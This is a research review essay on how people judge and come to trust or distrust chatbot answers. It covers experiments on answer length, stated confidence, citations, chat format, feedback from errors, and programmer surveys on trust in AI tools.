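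*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem. Often they copied in the problem and accepted the answer. For these users, estimating their own score mostly meant estimating ChatGPT's. They seem to have expected it to be right about 85% of the time, but only about 65% of the answers they submitted were correct. A second experiment, with 452 people, found the same pattern even with a bonus for accurate self-assessment.

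People who do these problems without AI usually show the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves and the strongest underestimate themselves. Fernandes and colleagues found that when people used ChatGPT, the effect disappeared and they generally overestimated themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a commentary on the study, suggests that this happens because AI lets novices produce work that looks like an expert's, so the work no longer shows how much they know. Novices themselves may also be unable to judge their knowledge from it. However, the experiment doesn't show that anyone came to think they were better at logic, because the four-point error was in their estimate of the score they got with ChatGPT's help.

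In film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people failed to use knowledge they had. In one experiment, participants without AI got about 1.7 of the six questions right when no money was at stake. Those who could ask the AI did so for 5.4 questions on average, leaving 0.6 to answer alone. Even if they knew the answer to every question they didn't ask about, they must have asked about roughly two thirds of the ones they could have got right alone. This made them worse off, because the AI was nearly always wrong.

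This is unusual, because people who get advice from another person typically move only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards the adviser's. Participants who could win or lose 10 cents per question asked the AI less often, about 4.9 times, and got more answers right. The researchers conclude that AI had reduced people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability.

The money did little to change how much people thought they knew. With 10 cents at stake, people with the AI still rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for people without it. The researchers had expected money to make people say "I don't know" more often, and the AI to weaken this effect. Instead, money had little or no effect, with or without the AI, and nearly all of the difference in how often people said "I don't know" came from whether they had the AI.

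### Knowledge of the subject or of language models?

Knowing how language models go wrong might protect people who don't know the subject, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Fernandes and colleagues found that people with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident in their answers and worse at judging how well they had done. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and still did much worse when the AI's advice was wrong. The course may have helped them somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

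Simple warnings have also had mixed results. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had read that the AI could make mistakes later reported noticing some, compared with 82% of people who hadn't. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often it was wrong, 24% and 21%. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings made no meaningful difference to medical students' diagnoses. Those students already gave ChatGPT's feedback less weight than people usually give to advice, so there may have been little trust for a warning to reduce.

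Doubting an answer also doesn't help much if a person can't supply a better one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors tried to diagnose rare blood diseases, then saw an AI's response and tried again. They tended to rate misleading responses lower, so many seem to have sensed a problem. But their second answers in these cases often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the AI's reasoning didn't help. The study is too small to show how large the effect was, but it fits with the engineering class, where students who found an error in ChatGPT's solution often still didn't reach the right one.

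Experts who have both subject knowledge and experience of chatbots seem to use both. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that scientists who tested a system on their own papers drew on both. To see how much each contributes, researchers would need to give the same answers to experts and non-experts, with and without training in how models fail. The results so far suggest that subject knowledge matters more, because it lets a person replace a wrong answer with a right one, but this is only my guess until someone runs that study.

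Knowledge of language models probably helps most when it is specific. Someone who knows that chatbots invent references can check that a cited source exists, and someone in Cardiff who knows that they mix up English and Welsh rules can ask specifically about the rules in Wales. Someone who knows only that chatbots make mistakes can't tell which answers to doubt.

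## What makes a wrong answer convincing?

People who can't judge an AI answer's claims can still see how long it is, how certain it sounds and whether it has links. The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, predicts that people will rely on such surface features when they can't weigh the content. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, argue that health questions encourage this because people looking up symptoms are often anxious and have few ways to check what they read.

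Relying on such cues is reasonable if they are more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets 80 answers in 100 right, and sounds certain in 72 of those 80 but in only 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Then 92% of the certain-sounding answers are right, compared with 36% of the rest, and a reader who trusts certainty will do well. But if the chatbot sounds certain in 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, the certain-sounding answers are right 80% of the time, the same as all its answers, and the reader learns nothing from the tone.

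### Two gaps between the model and its readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much readers could learn from the text of an answer. They compared readers' judgements with the model's internal confidence in the answer, which ordinary users don't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model computed for the letter it picked from A to D. For trivia questions with short answers, the researchers gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

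GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the main experiment, 122 US adults each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance the answer was right.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into bands by confidence. They took the absolute difference between each band's average confidence and its share of right answers, then averaged these differences, weighting each band by its number of answers. For example, if readers give 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and 60% of those are right, and give 40 answers a 50% chance and 45% of those are right, the error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 points. Readers' actual error was about 29 points for GPT-3.5, while the model's internal confidence was much closer to its actual accuracy.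 On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Some of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread them evenly across levels of the models' internal confidence, which probably made hard questions more common than usual. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, and readers couldn't have known how the questions were chosen.

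The other gap is in telling right answers from wrong ones. One measure of this is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The difficulty of the questions can't easily explain this gap, because both columns describe the same answers. The models' internal numbers contained a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it never reached the reader. People who thought they knew a topic well did no better. With GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half of such questions right on their own scored 60%, and the others scored 58%, a difference that could easily be chance.

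In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, 33% of the changes corrected a mistake, 39% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 28% replaced one wrong answer with another.

Their doubts were somewhat useful. The models were right on about half of all the questions, so people did tend to change the answers that were more likely to be wrong. When they changed a wrong answer, they chose the right one a little over half the time, which is better than picking at random from the other three options. They still lost more correct answers than they gained, because they couldn't tell which of the answers they doubted were right.

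All three models are now old. A current one would get far more of these questions right, so people who sided with it 82% of the time might be trusting it too little. The experiment is evidence about how well people judge AI answers, not about how accurate those answers are today.

### Length

In another experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest kind, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

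Readers were most confident in long explanations, less confident in short ones, and least confident in bare answers. The Bayes factor for long versus short explanations was 25, meaning the results were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. This measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The extra words didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same scale as before, readers scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare answers.

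A smaller study complicates this. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems with answers from GPT-5 and asked whether each answer was correct. The researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning in seven of the answers, so a careful reader could see that the two didn't match.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
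|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 20% |

People rejected right short answers about as often as wrong ones, so they seem to have been unable to tell them apart. They did best with medium-length answers. But each problem came with an answer of only one length, so the seven wrong answers included just two or three of each length, and one unusually obvious mistake could produce the whole pattern. An answer also doesn't have to be long to persuade, since people preferred ChatGPT's legal advice to lawyers' longer advice.

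How well an answer's length indicates whether it is right depends on the task. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how well the length of a model's output separates right answers from wrong ones, again on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Length scored between 76% and 97% in open-ended mathematics, but between 52% and 80% on multiple-choice questions. In the mathematics, output was longer on harder problems, so very long output was probably a sign of a wrong answer, and a reader who took it as a sign of knowledge would be misled.

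### Stated certainty

Readers respond strongly to how sure an answer sounds. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in certainty raised readers' confidence, for every model and both types of question, with Bayes factors above 100.

Labels have a smaller effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, sometimes with a label showing the chatbot's confidence. People rated answers labelled "high confidence" about 0.15 points more accurate than answers labelled "low confidence". This effect is small, but about as large as the difference between their ratings of right and wrong answers. A label unrelated to accuracy could therefore cancel out people's slight ability to tell right answers from wrong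 ones. The label stopped having an effect once they learned whether the answer was right, which people at home seldom do.

People also disagree about what a confidence label means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took "85% confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. The sample is too small and young to show how common each interpretation is, but people who think the chatbot has already checked its answer have less reason to check it themselves.

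### A chat or an encyclopedia page

The same words can seem more believable when they look like part of a conversation. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants got short general-knowledge texts as an encyclopedia page, a chatbot reply that appeared as if it were being typed, or speech from a voice assistant. Half of the texts contained errors, some of which needed no special knowledge to spot. One text advised making loud noises when you meet a wolf so that it wouldn't notice you.

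Overall, people found the texts more credible from the chatbot and voice assistant than from the encyclopedia. They were also worse at telling accurate texts from faulty ones when listening to the voice assistant. The result for the chatbot is less certain because people did significantly worse with it than with the encyclopedia page only in the second experiment. The effects were modest. Format's effect on how well people told the texts apart accounted for 3% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the second.

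When Anderl and colleagues asked how trustworthy each type of source was in general, participants ranked online encyclopedias first. But they had just rated the same texts higher when the texts came from a chatbot or voice assistant. Surveys asking whether people trust chatbots could therefore underestimate how readily they believe a particular answer.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found a clearer effect with false health claims. Their 405 participants in Poland rated the credibility of two true and two false claims on a scale from 1 to 5. One false claim was that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication.

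| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | about 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The chat format made false claims more believable and left true ones about the same, which nearly halved the difference between them. But the forum format had a larger effect than the ChatGPT format, which suggests the effect isn't specific to AI. The conversational format may not be the only cause either, because the forum posts came from a username that hinted at medical expertise. Even in the ChatGPT format, the average rating of the false claims was below the middle of the scale, so people leaned towards disbelief. They also saw still images and couldn't reply, so both this study and the one by Anderl and colleagues are weak evidence about real conversations.

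### Links

Links should be a better cue than length or tone because readers can follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, a 2025 experiment on chatbot answers, people trusted answers with citations significantly more. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) also tested the effect of bad links. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. Some participants saw the answers with links, and others saw the same text without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings to measure trust.

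Links raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. For seven of the questions, the researchers made a second version with one link replaced by a broken or irrelevant one. People trusted those answers about as much, rating them only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are wrong, which goes slightly further than their experiment supports. They replaced only one link in each answer and didn't change the text. The experiment shows that people don't react to one bad link, but not that they would believe a false answer because it had links, or fail to notice if every link were dead.

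### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did use false answers. They gave 308 US adults eight questions each, all with two possible answers, along with responses from an invented AI called Theta that was right half the time. Each response came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a trial run, so a wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one.

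The two middle columns of the table show how often participants agreed with Theta. The last two show how many questions they would get right with another AI if they agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates. One column is for an AI that is right half the time, as Theta was, and the other is for an AI that is right 90% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Participants' accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
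|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. This helped people tell the two apart a little, but they still accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

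Sources alone worked best with an AI as poor as Theta. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, an explanation alone does better than sources alone, because it leads people to accept more answers and most of those answers are right. The last column is only a rough guide, since people at home may doubt a good AI less than these participants doubted Theta.

A bad link made no difference in Li and Aral's experiment, but Theta's sources made people a little more accurate because they were real, relevant and mostly correct. Someone who opened them could find out that Theta was wrong. When it was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that gap may come from the sort of person who opens links. Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened one. Sources also raised people's confidence in their final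 answer when Theta was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 for answers without an explanation.

The other feature that helped people reject wrong answers was a contradiction in the explanation, which occurred in three of the twelve wrong answers. One answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions were unplanned and occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Even so, a contradiction made strikingly little difference, given that people could have rejected the Brazil answer using only the numbers in it, without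 following a link or knowing anything about South America.

### Is a chatbot's own confidence a useful guide?

A reader who can't judge an answer could ask the chatbot how sure it is, but its estimate may be too high. In a Carnegie Mellon University study, people and four chatbots estimated their performance before and after tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that both people and chatbots tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only people lowered their estimates after doing badly. Gemini predicted that it would identify 10 of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.

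The chatbots weren't overconfident at everything. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an earlier poster about the research, reports that ChatGPT's confidence in its predictions of American football games was about right on average, while people were slightly underconfident. But neither was much good at telling which of their predictions would come true.

Those chatbots are now old, and newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, which penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones, so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.10 and was, if anything, underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.37. Two models beat the human tester, but newer models weren't always better than older ones.

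In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 roughly matched its accuracy in the easier of two conditions, but the model was mildly overconfident when the evidence for the answer was buried. In that harder condition, GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence below 90% for only five of 123 answers, and four of those five were wrong. Low confidence was therefore a good warning but a rare one, and the other 22 wrong answers all came with confidence of 90% or more.

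This fits the advice that Trent Cash, who led the Carnegie Mellon study, gives in Bittel's article. He suggests that when a question matters, users ask the chatbot how confident it is and distrust the answer if the confidence is low. High confidence deserves much less weight unless the user knows that the model is well calibrated on that sort of question, which few users will.

A model's stated confidence can be unreliable even when the model has better information internally. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models nearly always reported close to maximum confidence, whether they were right or wrong, though the probabilities they computed for their words separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests one reason, which is that stated confidence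 may mostly reflect how firmly the model has settled on an answer.

### Are readers to blame?

People learned these cues from dealing with other people, and the cues often work in that setting. Someone who can explain a point at length usually knows more about it than someone who can't, and a person who is unsure may frown or hesitate. Danny Oppenheimer, another of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, notes in Bittel's article that AI gives people fewer such signs. The way chatbots write may therefore be more to blame for misplaced trust than the way people read.

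Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why the text doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty. People tend to prefer detailed explanations, so training on their ratings may reward text that is too convincing. Or, once the model has written an answer, the most probable next words may be ones that support it.

There is better evidence that readers would benefit from wording that reflects the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the ratings from their second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. For all three models, readers' estimates in this subset were closer to the model's true accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So people weren't wrong to listen to "I am sure", but in the original explanations such phrases had too little to do with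 the model's confidence.

A company that makes its AI express more doubt may lose some of its users' trust, though. Li and Aral also tested answers that highlighted statements in green if web pages supported them and in orange if web pages contradicted or didn't support them. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, nearly twice as much as links raised it, and answers with only orange highlighting lost more trust than those with both colours. Some of this loss was probably deserved, because the researchers had used orange for claims on which they had found conflicting evidence.

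Wording that matched the models' internal confidence helped participants in the multiple-choice experiments recognise doubtful answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. They could see that the model might be wrong about a physics question, but they didn't know enough physics to answer it themselves.

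## Does trust rise or fall as people use chatbots more?

Someone who uses a chatbot every day reads hundreds of its answers in a year, but can learn how far to trust it only from the answers they later find out were right or wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that show how much this feedback matters.

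### Five conversations with an advisor

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to say on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. Participants got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

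Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a chat window and answered them again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

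In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the advisor was right about half the time. In the harsher third experiment, the fifth question was the one the participant had been most sure of and had answered correctly, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many people switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question.

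| Fifth question | Feedback? | Advisor right on all of the first four | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people got feedback, they followed the advisor much less if it had been wrong before, but its record made no detectable difference when they got none. In the last row, the advisor that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more people than the one that had always been right, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

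The 67% in the third row is the share of participants who gave up a correct answer because an advisor with a perfect record argued against it. On average, participants had been 95% confident in that answer.

The 61% in the first row looks worse than it is. On a question with two options, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other option. But four errors aren't enough to show that an advisor is always wrong. Suppose someone's earlier experience of chatbots is worth nine right answers and one wrong one. After four more wrong answers, the record is nine right and five wrong, or 64% right, which is still better than guessing. But participants rated this advisor's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many of them followed advice from a source they considered unreliable.

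### Did people forget the errors?

Even without feedback, people rejected about half of the wrong answers. In the third experiment, the first four questions were ones the participant felt sure about. When the advisor disagreed with participants on one of these, they changed their minds 81% of the time if the advisor was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But they then trusted the advisor on the fifth question as much as people whose advisor had been right all along.

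That looks a lot like Gell-Mann amnesia, but Jones and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. People may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. They had good reason to hesitate, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. When the advisor contradicted one of these answers, the person was nearly as likely to be mistaken as the advisor.

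Crichton's physicist knew that the newspaper was wrong, whereas these participants only disagreed with the advisor, which is much weaker evidence of an error. Most people who ask a chatbot about subjects they only partly know are probably more like the participants.

### Does a chatbot have to earn trust?

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people trusted the AI advisor from the start. The researchers had expected them to be wary at first and come to trust it as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, the AI changed people's minds in 83% of first conversations where it disagreed with them. After four right answers, the figure was 90%, which wasn't a significant increase.

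A bad record had a larger effect, as long as people knew about it. In the first experiment, the share of disagreeing people whom the always-wrong advisor won over fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. For the advisor that was right half the time, it fell from 77% to 54%. In the second experiment, where nobody got feedback, there was no systematic change.

The researchers conclude that trust in these systems starts high and people lose it rather than gain it, which is probably a little too strong. In the comparison of 83% with 90%, the AI advisor was mostly right in the first conversation but right only half the time in the last, which made it harder for the AI to succeed in the last one. When the researchers compared conversations in which right and wrong answers were equally common, a good record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%. They hadn't planned that analysis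 and the result was only just significant, but it suggests that trust can still grow a bit.

Participants' high trust in the first conversation may have come from earlier experience with other chatbots. They had never used this advisor, but many had presumably used ChatGPT, and 94% of those who talked to the AI in the fourth experiment worked out that it was an AI.

### People as advisors

The fourth experiment also had other participants play the advisor, again with an assigned answer to defend. Everyone who received advice got feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. (This 83% includes conversations in which the advisor had agreed with them from the start, so it matches the earlier 83% by coincidence.)

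This doesn't show that people prefer advice from machines, because the human advisors were ordinary people arguing about hard questions, and about half the time they had to defend an answer they hadn't chosen. The AI's messages were also about four times as long. Even when the human advisors were defending the right answer, they made a false statement, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI.

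A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisors. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps the human advisors got little credit for being right because their explanations were muddled.

The third experiment separated the effect of an advisor's record from the effect of its arguments. Some participants got no conversation, only a line stating that the correct answer was, say, day 5. These bare hints persuaded 17% of people on the last question, compared with 42% for conversations. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from a source that had always been right, compared with 6% for a source that had always been wrong. So people can track whether a source is right without any rapport with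 it, and a chatbot's arguments then persuade them further.

### How far the results apply

The experiments differed from everyday chatbot use. No popular chatbot is wrong every time, and an ordinary chatbot will sometimes correct a mistake when the user objects. The AI advisors, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, argued for an assigned position and gave it up in only 4% of conversations. Participants weren't paid for right answers and weren't supposed to look anything up. All five conversations took place in one session, and everyone in the first three experiments was a student at the same US university.

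The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots mislead people at home. The effect of feedback is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it appeared in a comparison of two separate experiments and again in the third, where the researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not.

People who said they enjoy thinking hard were slightly more difficult to persuade. Those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, although they had answered more questions on those subjects correctly at the start.

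### Which mistakes people find out about

In ordinary life, whether and how soon people learn that a chatbot's answer was wrong depends on the subject. A cake with too much baking soda tastes wrong the same day, and a program with a missing bracket won't run. Advice about a diet or a pension may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then the outcome has many other possible causes. If a chatbot gets the date of a treaty wrong, most readers will never find out.

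Feedback on health advice can be misleading. Most colds clear up within about a week, so someone who tries a useless remedy on the second day will probably feel better soon afterwards. The doctors who tested a worthless drug on imaginary patients had the same problem.

A chatbot's mistakes are also especially hard to discover when they lead people to do nothing. Suppose it wrongly tells a tenant that the landlord can keep a deposit. The tenant gives up and may never learn that the advice was wrong. If it had wrongly said that the landlord must return the deposit, the tenant would have asked for the money and discovered the error when the landlord refused.

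If a chatbot were equally unreliable about baking and history, someone who used it for both would probably lose trust in its recipes first.

### Programmers use AI more and trusted it less

Programmers are a good group for studying how trust changes as use grows because they get unusually quick feedback on AI output, though code can run and still do the wrong thing. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes programmers' complaints about AI output that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes their time.

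Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, surveys tens of thousands of them every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. But between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

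| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | question changed |
| Trust their accuracy | – | 43% | 33% | question changed |
| Distrust their accuracy | – | 31% | 46% | question changed |
| Have a favourable view of them | over 70% | 72% | 60% | 62% |

People who were still learning to program followed the same pattern. From 2024 to 2025, their use of the tools rose from 63% to 73%, while the share with at least some trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 49% to 37%. Stack Overflow warns that a neutral option it added in 2025 changed how people answered. That could explain some of the fall in trust, but it can't easily explain the rise in distrust, because it should draw people away from both trust and distrust.

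Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) found that the share of respondents with a favourable view of AI hardly changed from a year earlier. It also reports that 87% had some level of trust in AI output, up from 31% in 2025, but this is a worse guide to the trend because the answers on offer had changed completely. (Stack Overflow's figures for 2025 vary slightly from page to page.) The most popular answer in 2026, with 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which someone who distrusts AI could also choose. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions at work.

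The survey's respondents also aren't a random sample. As Our World in Data points out, people who visit Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the survey. This may matter more each year, because in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% reported visiting the site less for simple questions now that they have AI. The programmers who are happiest with AI answers may therefore no longer see the survey, which would make programmers as a whole look more sceptical than they are. Stack Overflow also sells human-checked knowledge to companies, so it has some commercial interest in findings that people distrust AI.

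Still, a 15-point rise in distrust in one year is large, and it fits the results of the experiments with feedback if the tools made more errors than people had expected. Distrust could have risen even if the tools didn't get worse. Programmers may have given them harder work as they improved, or the people who started using them in 2025 may have done so reluctantly because their employers insisted. Trust also varied by country in 2025, from 22% in Germany to 56% in India. Programmers in both countries can use the same tools, so experience with the tools can't be the only thing that affects trust.

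### Why heavy users trust AI more

Trust in AI fell as use grew, but the most frequent users trust it most. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. In 2026, 71% of daily users had a favourable view of AI, compared with 62% of all respondents.

One possible explanation is that use builds trust, as people see the tool get things right. Another is that trust leads to use, since few people keep using a tool they think is unreliable. A third factor could cause both. For example, AI is better at some kinds of programming than others, and a programmer whose work suits it will use it more and see fewer mistakes.

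A hypothetical example shows how the link between use and trust can mislead. Suppose 100 programmers start using an AI tool every day, and 60 of them trust it. Over the next year, 30 of those 60 run into errors and stop trusting it, and nobody's trust rises. Of the 70 who now distrust it, 60 cut back to once a week, while the other ten keep using it daily because their bosses want them to. A survey would then find that 75% of daily users (30 of 40) trust the tool and that none of the weekly users do. Use would appear to build trust, even though using the tool only lowered trust in this group.

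Some evidence suggests that distrust puts people off using AI. In February 2026, Stack Overflow asked nearly 900 users what kept them from using AI to learn. Lack of trust in the results was the top answer among both weekly and daily users, but a larger share of weekly users gave it (47% versus 38%). This doesn't rule out the other explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot more or less for several months, then compare their trust.

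The same problem affects a survey of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of whom studied computer science. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found that students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for the rest. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than those who said they didn't or weren't sure (3.06 compared with 3.35). This difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers didn't test the students' understanding.

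The researchers also interviewed four students, whose accounts show trust both rising and falling. For two of them, trust changed when they found out whether ChatGPT had been right. Ishaan, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, had begun to trust it for finding information, but stopped trusting it for complex work after he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. Tom, a computer science undergraduate, checked its answers, found them "accurate or close enough", and came to trust it more, though not for important tasks.

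### What people say after meeting a hallucination

Not all users lose trust in chatbots when they notice an error. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 49% said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one.

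The 49% probably overstates how many people trust a chatbot as much as before after seeing it make an error. Only 68% of the users were sure they had come across a hallucination, and the percentages seem to include the other 32%. If all of that 32% reported no change in trust, then just 17% of users had seen a hallucination and trusted the chatbot as before, which is a quarter of those who had seen one. If none of them did, the share would be nearly three quarters, and the true figure could be anywhere in between.

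Trust that stays the same isn't always high. One participant had been "very skeptical from the beginning" and so wasn't disappointed by errors they already expected. Others had started with too much trust, including one who recalled believing, almost naively, that ChatGPT would very probably answer every question correctly.

Some people lost trust during the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", and another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, wondered about giving it up altogether. Neither seems to have known about hallucinations before. They may have read many wrong answers without losing any trust, then lost a great deal of it after seeing a single error in the survey.

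These are people's own accounts of how their trust changed, and nobody measured their trust beforehand. Someone who now distrusts chatbots may overestimate how much they used to trust them.

### A month of spotting fake news

Only one of these studies followed the same people for weeks. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 adults in the US and UK to judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged four new items alone.

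People were about 21 percentage points more accurate after talking to the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and searched the web. But they didn't learn to do the task themselves. On the new items at the end of each session, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in the first session. On the items at the start of each session, before they had talked to the chatbot, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance.

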